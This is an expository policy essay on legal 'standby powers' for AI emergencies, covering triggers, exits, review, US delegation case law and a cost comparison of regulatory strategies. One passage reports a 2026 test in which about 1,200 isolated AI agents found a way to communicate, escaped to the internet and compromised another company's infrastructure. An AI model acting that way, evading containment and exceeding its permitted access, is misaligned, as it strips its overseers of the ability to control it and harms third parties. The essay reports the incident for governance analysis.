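# Standby Powers for the AI Transition: Policy Instruments That Can Be Switched On Without New Legislation

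## What a standby power is and what it is made of

A standby power is a legal authority that a legislature enacts in advance but that has no effect until an official activates it. The official may do so only when a condition set out in the law is met. When the measure taken under it ends, the power goes dormant until it is next activated. Governments have long kept such powers for wars and economic crises, and some lawmakers now want them for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress since July 2026, is one attempt to create them.

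An early American example is a 1792 law that let the President send the militia against insurrections, provided that he first issued a proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. Congress passed it while people in western Pennsylvania and further south were resisting a federal tax on whiskey. George Washington issued such a proclamation in August 1794, and when the insurgents carried on, he took command of the troops. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019), which recounts this episode, separates presidential powers that are "continuously available" from those that stay dormant until the President formally declares a national emergency. In 1973 a Senate committee counted some 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extraordinary authority in an emergency, the vast majority of them dormant.

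### The AI terms

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks, from writing text to operating a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that during this learning phase, called training, the model passes data through layers of connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. Each strength is a number called a weight. The full set of weights is, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with a copy of the file and enough computer chips can run it and may also be able to undo its safeguards.

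Deployment means making a model available to others. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), counts only access for third parties and excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. So a company that runs a model solely for its own staff has not deployed it, and a power to suspend "deployment" in that sense would not cover that use.

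A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. SB 53 defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later modifications. Because such thresholds become outdated, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, favors letting an agency define the term and keep the definition current.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The *International AI Safety Report*, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. A test at OpenAI in July 2026 came close to loss of control. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) found a way to communicate even though OpenAI had tried to isolate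 them from one another. They escaped to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The phrase "AI transition" covers both economic disruption and runaway systems. Winter and Bullock define transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A change of that size would affect wages as well as security. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could cut employment and pay substantially. A government might therefore want one standby power that takes a dangerous model offline within hours and another that starts supporting laid-off workers within weeks. Both would need the same legal parts, though their triggers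 and exits would differ greatly.

### The six parts

1. The enabling law is the statute that creates the power. It can also impose a readiness duty, an obligation that applies before any activation, such as keeping a tested means of shutting a system down. (So "no effect until activation" is true of the emergency measures, and not always of the statute around them.)
2. The trigger is the condition that must hold before activation is lawful. It may be measured, like an unemployment rate above a set figure, or judged, like a minister's reasonable belief that a model endangers life.
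3. An official activates the power. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976 this is the President, who must declare an emergency and specify which statutory powers the declaration switches on. The Justice Department, in *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require a National Emergency Declaration* (2016), applied the Act even to emergency statutes that do not themselves ask for a declaration, unless Congress has exempted them.
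4. The measures are the things the official may then order.
5. Review lets someone else overturn the decision: a court, the legislature, or both.
6. The exit settles when the measure ends, who may lift it early, and what the people under it must show first.

Perez identifies similar components in the narrower problem of halting AI systems. A stop button settles only what a person can physically interrupt. Somebody still has to decide who may press it, what evidence justifies pressing it and whose knowledge counts. Lawmakers have mostly left these questions unanswered. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None, including those seven, fully specifies when operation may resume.

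### An invented case, from enactment back to standby

Suppose a parliament passes a Model Suspension Act in March 2027. The Act lets the technology minister order a developer to withdraw a named frontier model from public use for up to 30 days. Before the minister can issue the order, the national testing institute must certify in writing that the model, despite its safeguards, gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon, and the minister must conclude that no milder step would be enough. The Act also creates a readiness duty, which applies from the Act's first day and requires every frontier developer to prove once a year that it can take a model offline within six hours.

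The minister issues no orders for nineteen months, while developers run their annual drills. Then, in October 2028, the institute's testers find wording that gets around the safeguards of a widely used model. The institute signs its certificate on a Tuesday morning. The minister considers asking the developer to block only biology questions, but learns that the same wording gets around that block too. The minister signs the order that evening, and the developer withdraws the model by midnight.

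The Act gives the developer a court hearing within seven days. The judge upholds the order for the public service but lets two hospitals keep a version that can only summarise patient notes. Parliament could revoke the order by a vote but chooses not to. Meanwhile, the developer builds a better filter. The institute retests the model on day 16 and withdraws its certificate, and the minister lifts the order on day 18. It would otherwise have lapsed on day 30. The power is back on standby, and the minister cannot use it again without a fresh certificate.

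If the developer had published the weights in September, the order would have bound the developer but would not have stopped any other copy from running.

### What a standby power resembles

A standby power is an authority that no one may use until a separate legal act activates it. Ordinary regulators hold their authority continuously, so a food inspector can close a dirty kitchen on any working day. The Congressional Research Service describes the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to steer the manufacture of military material, as a law permanently available to the President. The directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was an export-control measure, not a standby power designed for AI. A continuous power that an agency uses once in twenty years can look much like a dormant one, but the agency can use it without a separate act of activation.

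When a legislature passes emergency legislation after the event, the government has already acted without its consent. In the spring of 1861, Abraham Lincoln faced the secession of the southern states while Congress was not in session. He proclaimed a blockade of their ports on 19 April, and on 3 May he enlarged the army, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. In July he told Congress that he had taken these steps, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that it would ratify them. Congress did approve the larger army, but if it had refused, the recruits would already have been in uniform. Legislators consent to a standby power in advance, so they must guess what the emergency will look like.

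AI companies have made promises that are similar in form. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not ready. In its example, X is a "tripwire capability", the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model reaches the tripwire, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Because tests are imperfect, a cautious developer acts when the results suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

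A tripwire works much like a trigger, except that the company that made the promise can withdraw it. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, as resting on "conditional, or if-then, commitments". In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the previous policy already had an escape clause, in a footnote, in case competitors did not meet similar standards. Anthropic's reason for the change was that pausing alone might hand the lead to less careful developers, and it kept its existing safeguards, but it needed nobody's permission to drop the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fifth version in under five months.

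Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A minister whose legal trigger depended on such tests would face the same ambiguity, under legal scrutiny.

Regulators can also enforce if-then commitments, and California's SB 53 is a partial example. It requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework, but the developer may rewrite that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

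The same Californian law contains an example of an automatic rule. A general-purpose model becomes a frontier model when its training passes 10^26 operations, and its developer's duties follow without a decision by any official. Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators use conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. Such a rule is automatic if the event alone starts it, and a standby power if an official must first find that the event has happened and then choose to act. Automatic rules remove the risk that a minister hesitates, but also the chance for someone to notice that the threshold is wrong.

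A standby power most closely resembles a statute awaiting a commencement order. A British Act generally comes into force on the day of royal assent, as Who Runs Britain's *What happened to the Easter Act, 1928?* explains, but Parliament can include a clause that postpones the start. Such clauses are common. In 1993 the Lord Chancellor said that about 120 Acts passed since 1920 had them and were still not fully in force, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament.

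Britain's *Easter Act 1928* is an extreme case. It fixes Easter as the first Sunday after the second Saturday in April, but takes effect only if ministers make an Order in Council, a formal order in the monarch's name. Under section 2, ministers must first consider any opinion that a church has officially expressed, and both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the order. No government has ever made the order. In 1946 the Home Secretary explained that the Christian churches had reached no general agreement (Hansard, 1946). A bill to bring the Act into force came before the Lords in 1999 (Hansard, 1999), but the Act stayed dormant. In March 2015 a minister said that the government did not intend to bring it into force in the near future and saw no sign that the churches were keen, in an answer quoted in Law & Religion UK's *The date of Easter*.

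The Easter Act has an enabling law, an official, a measure and even a form of review in advance. It has no trigger, because the order does not depend on any event. It also has no exit, because the fixed date, once in force, would apply every year until Parliament passed another law. A commencement order works once, whereas an official can activate a standby power, end the measure and activate the power again. Drafters can also learn from the Act that a mild duty to consult can work like a veto in practice. Ministers only have to consider what the churches think, yet governments have treated the lack of church agreement as reason enough to do nothing.

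### Order expiry, sunset clauses and reversibility

People can mean different things when they call an emergency measure temporary. One meaning is order expiry, a time limit on a single activation, like the 30 days in the invented Act. Without a short limit, an activation can last for years. Woodrow Wilson's February 1917 emergency proclamation on water transport stayed in force until Congress ended it by statute in March 1921, more than two years after the armistice.

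A sunset clause ends the power itself on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, for example, let the President impose certain wage and price controls until it expired automatically in 1974. If a statute has both kinds of limit, its drafters must also decide what happens to an order still in force when the Act expires.

Neither limit guarantees reversibility, the degree to which ending a measure restores the earlier state of affairs. If an official orders a developer to publish a model's weights for 30 days so that outside experts can look for flaws, copies will remain after the order lapses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released". An order to delete the weights is also hard to reverse. When it expires, the developer may lawfully have the model again but would have to rebuild it,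 and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Suspension is much milder, though a small firm whose only product is unavailable for a month may have lost its customers by the time the order lapses. A wage subsidy can end on schedule, but a worker who stayed in a failing firm because of it does not get those months back.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If a minister delays a suspension order and the developer publishes the model's weights in the meantime, no later order can take the model out of use.

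## The case for preparing powers before they are needed

A government without standby powers has to wait for a new law, which can take much longer than the days a minister might lose by hesitating to use an existing power. Between 2019 and 2024, the European Union took an average of 17 months to pass a law when its Parliament and the member states' governments agreed at first reading, and 39 months when they needed a second (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). According to the Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), 86% of laws passed at first reading. In 2023, the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law.

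AI models change a lot in the 17 months the EU takes, on average, to pass a law at first reading. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on the newer, harder tasks. If that pace continued, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year and about 26-fold in 17 months. If a standby power took two weeks to activate, the horizon would grow by about 10% in that time.

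The doubling time of AI time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Each tenfold rise in the horizon also doesn't mean the same gain in ability. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

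Scholars of regulation call the mismatch between technology and law the pacing problem.

### Four premises

Winter and Bullock respond to the pacing problem with a strategy they call radical optionality. They argue that governments should hold back from strict rules for now while building the institutions, information channels and legal authorities they would need to regulate well later. They base this on four premises: transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, its effects are deeply uncertain, governments will inevitably have to oversee it to some degree, and the capacity to do so takes years to build.

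They leave the defence of the first premise to others. The best current critique of it is probably Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour tidy problems over messy real work. Some of METR's latest results are consistent with this. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can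 check the answer.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. These findings are taken from the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check them very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

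This dispute is about speed, and the premise allows for slow progress. If real work improved at the benchmark's pace, a 41-fold gap would mean a lag of about 19 months. Naam finds that real work is improving much more slowly, so the lag could be far longer, but it would have to exceed ten years to defeat the premise.

The second premise is harder to reconcile with Winter and Bullock's own conclusion. They place themselves between two camps, which they caricature as "we don't know enough; do nothing" and "we know enough; regulate today". But if nobody can foresee what transformative AI will do, it is unclear how a legislature could know which powers to prepare. Their own examples illustrate the difficulty. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor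 vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

A trigger tied to one test or one number could become outdated in the same way. Winter and Bullock therefore favour powers that are useful whatever happens, such as the power to demand information, and definitions that an agency can update. For a standby power, this means a fairly broad trigger, which is easier to abuse, and I don't think they solve that problem in their essay.

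Winter and Bullock argue by analogy that oversight of AI is inevitable. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and AI may come to matter about as much to armies as nuclear fission did. The writer Adam Thierer and other defenders of "permissionless innovation" reply that existing law and voluntary standards can provide that oversight. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, on top of general powers over consumer protection and product recalls. So oversight could be inevitable and still not require a new statute.

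Winter and Bullock's strongest argument for preparing powers early is that companies can agree on an excellent safety standard and still have no legal way to make a defecting company follow it. Another argument is that officials who lack a purpose-built power will use one written for another purpose, as they did with the export-control directive against Anthropic's models. Legislators are therefore choosing between a power designed for the problem and one adapted to it.

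Britain's Coronavirus Act is a counterexample to the fourth premise, that capacity takes years. The 347-page Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after ministers introduced the bill, according to the New Law Journal. Legislatures can evidently move fast when they are frightened enough, but they may also write worse law. A House of Commons committee found that the Act's safeguards were weaker than those in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's standing emergency law. It thought ministers could have used the 2004 Act as a stopgap while Parliament examined the new bill properly. The House of Lords Constitution Committee accepted that the pandemic justified the rush, but repeated that fast-tracking is acceptable "only in exceptional circumstances".

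Passing a law is also quicker than building the capacity to carry it out. When Parliament passed emergency pandemic legislation in 2020, Britain already had a health service and epidemiologists to implement it. A government that passed an AI law in a week would still need people who can test a frontier model and secure storage for the information developers give them. Winter and Bullock think recruiting those people and setting up secure testing takes years.

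That raises the opposite worry, that it is already too late. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing humans, may be less than a year away. If so, capacity that takes three years to build would come too late, and a government should start with whatever it can finish soonest, probably the statute, the readiness duties and a few borrowed experts. Capacity can also be lost. One reader of Bullock (2026) cited a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and argued that it is hard to build up expert staff in an agency without political independence.

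### What Winter and Bullock recommend, and what they leave out

Much of their list is about information. Developers would report sensitive details, such as safety test results, to a government agency and publish less sensitive ones. Winter and Bullock think the burden would be tiny. Under an abandoned Biden administration proposal, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Independent auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Employees would get legal protection for reporting a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law. California's SB 53 protects only staff who work on catastrophic risks.

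Winter and Bullock also want a permanent legal basis and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Its British counterpart gets about ten times as much funding. They also propose a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call in during an emergency, and federal security standards to make model weights harder to steal. They want Congress to leave state AI laws in place until it has a federal replacement, since overriding them and then passing nothing would leave Congress with fewer options than before.

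They call the strategy radical because they would spend almost any amount of money and political capital on it. They think that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being a waste, the remaining 5% would justify it many times over. This seems right about money but less convincing about political capital, which a government can't borrow and might need for the strict rules themselves.

Of their recommendations, only the conditional rules come close to a standby power. They deliberately left out any large expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act. They accept that a loss of control, or terrorists with an AI-designed pathogen, would call for fast executive action, but they fear that a government could use the same powers to entrench itself or punish its enemies. Their example is the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which, in their view, the government appeared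 to turn powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract negotiation. They add that in a real emergency one might want the executive to be able to use its powers in exactly this way.

They rely mainly on elected politicians to supervise the powers they recommend and prevent misuse. In the United States this would be Congress and the White House, and in the EU it would be Parliament. They also suggest a law allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. Bullock admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers.

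So someone arguing for a power to suspend frontier models can use the four premises, but also needs to argue that safeguards would keep wrongful use rare.

### Legislate now, or wait

People who favour immediate strict rules propose either a ban on some AI research or a licensing system like the one for new medicines, in which a developer must first show that a model is safe. Their strongest argument is that extinction is irreversible, so even a small chance of it might outweigh a large and likely benefit. Mowshowitz thinks that if recursive self-improvement arrives as soon as the trend suggests, it would probably kill everyone, and that "we could stop the labs".

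Winter and Bullock reply to the argument from infinite harm that research would carry on in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Because the stakes are enormous on both sides, their size can't settle the matter. This reply is fair, but it is much weaker against someone who simply thinks that disaster is likely. In the podcast conversation *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), they make the more practical complaint that the European precautionary approach risks producing rules that regulators lack the expertise to enforce. This is a strong objection to licensing, where an official has to judge each model, and a weaker one to a flat prohibition, which is crude but easier to administer.

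Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, argues for waiting by using the finance concept of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. When the investment is hard to undo and the future is unclear, the right to wait is valuable in itself because the firm will know more when it decides. Rinehart argues that regulators hold such an option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve, and that a premature rule uses it up. Rinehart adds that existing law covers a lot in the meantime, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

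I find the finance argument good but doubt its conclusion, because a regulator can hold an authority in reserve only if a legislature has granted it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, makes a similar point about companies. A real option requires a credible right to act later, and a firm that merely waits learns nothing about using AI in its own organisation. The study therefore adds a limited pilot as a third choice between deploying and waiting. A standby power, with its drills and testers, is rather like that pilot.

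Whether waiting pays also depends on how fast one learns and how fast the harm arrives. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works this out for climate policy. A planner must decide how far to cut emissions before knowing how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. If the planner waits for a measurement, the expected saving is

(α² / 4θ) × (variance before the measurement − variance after it),

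where α scales the damage and θ the cost of cutting emissions. The more the planner learns, the more waiting saves. But if some damage during the wait is permanent, the planner must subtract a penalty for it, and a large enough penalty makes early action cheaper. Fast learning and slow harm favour waiting, while slow learning and sudden harm favour acting early.

AI is probably closer to the second case, at least for dangerous models. Developers can redact the best evidence, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. Rinehart is right that detection matters, and Winter and Bullock's reporting duties would help. But once a regulator detects something, someone needs the authority to act on it.

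### A worked comparison

A little arithmetic helps to show what the three positions disagree about. Let p be the chance that strict rules prove necessary, and C the cost of having imposed them if they don't. D is the harm from each month of delay when they are necessary. A legislature takes L months to pass a law, and an official takes l months to activate a standby power. That power costs K to maintain, and there is a chance q that someone activates it wrongly, at a cost of W. The expected costs are then:

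- strict rules now: (1 − p)C
- legislating later: pDL
- a standby power: pDl + K + qW

This example uses p = 0.2, C = 20, D = 10, L = 12, l = 0.5, K = 1, q = 0.05 and W = 40. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them for AI, and the units are arbitrary. The expected loss is 16 from imposing strict rules now, 24 from legislating later, and 4 from the standby power. The table changes one assumption at a time.

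| Assumption | Strict rules now | Legislate later | Standby power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Chance of wrongful activation is 50% | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Standby power works half the time, and the failures wait for legislation | 16 | 24 | 15.5 |
| Early rules miss the danger half the time, and the failures wait for legislation | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| Legislation takes 17 months | 16 | 34 | 4 |
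| Legislation takes six days | 16 | 0.4 | 4 |

The Coronavirus Act, in the last row, is a problem for the case for standby powers. On the starting figures, a legislature that can reliably pass a good law in under two months doesn't need them. However, the formula is too favorable to hurried laws, because it assumes that the law is sound and that competent people are in place to enforce it.

The ranking also depends on p, the chance that strict rules prove necessary. With the other figures fixed, waiting ranks first if p is below about 3%, strict rules now rank first if it is above 68%, and the standby power ranks first in between. Much of the disagreement between Rinehart and Mowshowitz is probably about p, and no legal design will resolve it.

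A standby power is worse than adopting strict rules now if the chance of wrongful activation exceeds 35%. A 5% chance each year adds up to about 40% over a decade, which puts the loss from the standby power at 18.

### Premature use and false comfort

Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a regulator given a new power will start to see reasons to use it. They rightly answer that reporting duties and better hiring are hard to abuse, but a power to switch off a company's main product is much more drastic. A minister under pressure after a frightening news story may use it because nothing else is immediately available. Extra steps before activation, such as requiring a certificate from independent testers, would help but take time. On the starting figures, each added month of procedure loses 2 units, the same amount the government gains by cutting the chance of wrongful activation by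 five percentage points. A two-week check would easily be worth the delay if it prevented even a few wrongful activations, but a six-month inquiry almost certainly wouldn't be.

The power may also make legislators complacent. Once it is law, they can tell voters that they have dealt with dangerous AI, and put off the ordinary rules. The delay does no harm if the power works. If the power works only half the time and has doubled the wait for legislation to 24 months, the expected loss rises to 27.5, compared with 24 without a standby power.

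## What a legislature may delegate in advance

In June 1794 Congress gave the President the power to lay an embargo on all ships in American ports whenever he thought public safety required it, but only while Congress was not in session. Justice Clarence Thomas cites this law in his dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court tariff case that is now a major precedent on the reach of emergency powers. The embargo law plainly created a standby power, but the Constitution gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress, and litigants have argued for two centuries that the President is making law when he decides whether a statute takes effect.

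American courts have mostly rejected that argument. They reason that Congress makes the law when it passes the statute, and the executive only determines whether the condition for it to take effect has been met. Lawyers call such statutes contingent legislation.

### Laws that wait for a fact

The first major precedent for contingent legislation came from a trade dispute. In 1809 Congress banned imports from Britain and France, which were interfering with neutral shipping. The ban expired in May 1810, and a new Act provided that if one country stopped interfering and the other did not, the ban would revive against the one that continued. The President was to proclaim when this condition had been met. In November 1810 President Madison proclaimed that France had changed its edicts, and the ban revived against Britain. In the case of the brig *Aurora* (1813), a lawyer objected that this gave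 a proclamation the force of law, but the Supreme Court saw no reason why Congress could not revive an Act conditionally. Madison's finding was probably wrong, because France had gone on seizing American ships.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that precedent in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty. Under section 3, the President had to suspend the exemption for any exporting country whose own duties on American goods he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Congress had fixed the replacement duties in advance, for example 3 cents a pound on coffee and 10 cents on tea. The President could act as often as the condition arose and for as long as he thought just, so the power returned to standby after each use. Importers argued that section 3 gave him legislative power and that this made the whole Act invalid.

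The Court rejected the challenge, reasoning that Congress had already decided that suspension should follow a named event and that the President was merely its agent for finding out whether the event had happened. That reasoning understates the President's discretion under the statute, since he had to judge whether a foreign duty was unreasonable and how long a suspension should last. Two justices thought section 3 unconstitutional for roughly that reason.

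By 1928 the Court had adopted a more candid test. The Tariff Act of 1922 required the President to adjust duties to equalize production costs at home and in the main competing country. The Tariff Commission first had to investigate and hear the interested parties. The President could not change a duty by more than 50%, any change took effect only after thirty days, and he had to modify or end the change when the cost difference changed. In 1924 Calvin Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, which came mainly from Germany, from 4 to 6 cents a pound, the largest increase the Act allowed. J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co., a New York importer, objected to paying the extra 2 cents.

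In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a duty imposed under the Tariff Act of 1922. Chief Justice Taft accepted that the President exercised some discretion, but wrote that a delegation is lawful if Congress lays down "an intelligible principle" that the official must follow. He added that if Congress cannot tell when a law should take effect, because that depends on future conditions, it may leave the decision to an executive. This is probably the most useful passage in the case law for a standby power. The 1922 Act is also a good model for drafters, since it had a trigger, an independent investigation, a cap on the measure and a requirement to end it.

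In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the US Supreme Court struck down a provision that let the President ban the interstate shipment of oil produced in excess of state quotas. It did so because the provision lacked a trigger, as Congress had not indicated when the President should impose the ban.

### How much guidance is enough

The intelligible-principle test is still the law, and it is easy to pass. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) was a challenge to the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers. The Federal Communications Commission sets the levy that pays for the fund, and Congress had not specified the amount. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because the statute specified whom the Commission must serve and with what services, and limited the levy to what was sufficient to fund those services. The Court also refused to apply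 a stricter test to laws that raise revenue.

However, Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an official's action will affect the entire national economy. This matters for AI because the same power could have minor effects one year and enormous effects a few years later. Suspending one of twenty similar chatbots would do little, but if the suspended model ran hospital records and payment systems, a court might want more guidance from the statute than "when the public interest requires". The trigger in the hypothetical Model Suspension Act, which depends on a testing institute's certificate, should satisfy a court in either case.

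In his tariff dissent, Thomas argues that Congress may freely delegate most of its powers, including the power over foreign trade, but may never delegate the making of rules under which people lose life, liberty or property. He includes the regulation of trade between the states in what Congress may not delegate, however clearly the statute is worded. On this theory, Congress could give the President very wide power over AI exports but almost none to write the rules for a domestic shutdown. No other justice joined the dissent, so the risk is minor. A drafter can reduce it further by putting the rule itself in the statute and leaving the official only the finding that triggers it.

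### The tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) contains the best-known American standby power. Once the President declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, he may "investigate", "regulate", "prohibit" and otherwise control transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. In early 2025 Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs on nearly all imports. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

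On 20 February 2026 the Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied mainly on the text, reasoning that a tariff is a tax and that none of the Act's nine verbs means "tax". No President had found a taxing power in the Act for half a century. When Congress does delegate tariffs, it mentions duties and sets limits, such as a 15% cap and a 150-day limit.

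Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorization from Congress before reading an old or vague statute to grant a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court had used it to stop the environmental regulator from pushing the whole country away from coal. The government argued that emergency statutes should be exempt because they are meant to cover the unforeseen. Roberts disagreed, quoting a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis, and that Congress could end one only with a veto-proof majority.

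Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence cites an English case from 1841 that reflects the same idea. The manager of a mine had borrowed money on the owner's credit to deal with a sudden emergency. The court held that the power to manage a mine did not include the power to borrow, even in an emergency.

Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of Roberts's opinion. Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Ronald Levin concludes that the major questions doctrine now looks weaker. Barrett treats it as ordinary interpretation, and nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided the case differently without the doctrine.

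Levin may be right about tariffs, but the count of justices could be different for AI. The three dissenters have all applied the doctrine in earlier cases, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the main dissent, wanted an exception for foreign affairs. The dissenters might well join Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett in a dispute over a purely domestic AI order, but they might not if the government presents the same order as an export control.

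### An old broad statute or a new narrow one

The case for a new statute predates the tariff ruling. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restrictions on frontier models would certainly raise a major question and that no existing agency has authority over what models can do, so Congress must grant that authority explicitly. The paper rejects the Defense Production Act, which it considers the most tempting substitute. A court might accept that advanced chips are the kind of scarce supply the Act covers, but anyone can copy a file of model weights, and a law for securing supply is a poor basis for restricting access. Since a 2024 ruling, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of its statute.

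Mark and Scher are mostly concerned with permanent licensing, but a court may also reject a single temporary order, even if the government argues that it is claiming much less power. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control used a broadly worded public health law to halt evictions for a time, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency.

If a President used IEEPA to make an American company withdraw a model, the tariff ruling would do only limited damage to the government's case. Roberts's majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the Act allows, and cutting off foreign users looks much more like a prohibition than a tax. An order covering American users is harder to defend. The threat must come largely from abroad and the property must involve a foreign interest, and a model built in San Francisco and used in Ohio fits neither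 condition very well. Courts would therefore probably uphold an order under IEEPA that cut off foreign access, but not one that withdrew the model for everyone.

The government may not need a general power to shut off models. Its June 2026 directive to Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, but the company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not distinguish them from other users. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so anyone challenging it would first have had to find out which statute it relied on.

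Broad old statutes also have a practical advantage because courts are slow. The IEEPA tariffs lasted about a year, and the government had collected more than $200 billion by the time it lost. Importers can at least get refunds, but a developer whose model is offline for a month gets its judgment long after the order has ended, even if it wins. An official who cares only about the next thirty days would choose the broad statute, but anyone who wants to keep the power for later emergencies should prefer a narrow one, because the first serious loss in court removes the power for all of them.

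Justice Gorsuch gives Congress its own reason to write delegations narrowly. If the Court reads an ambiguous statute as giving the President a power, the President can veto any bill that would take it back.

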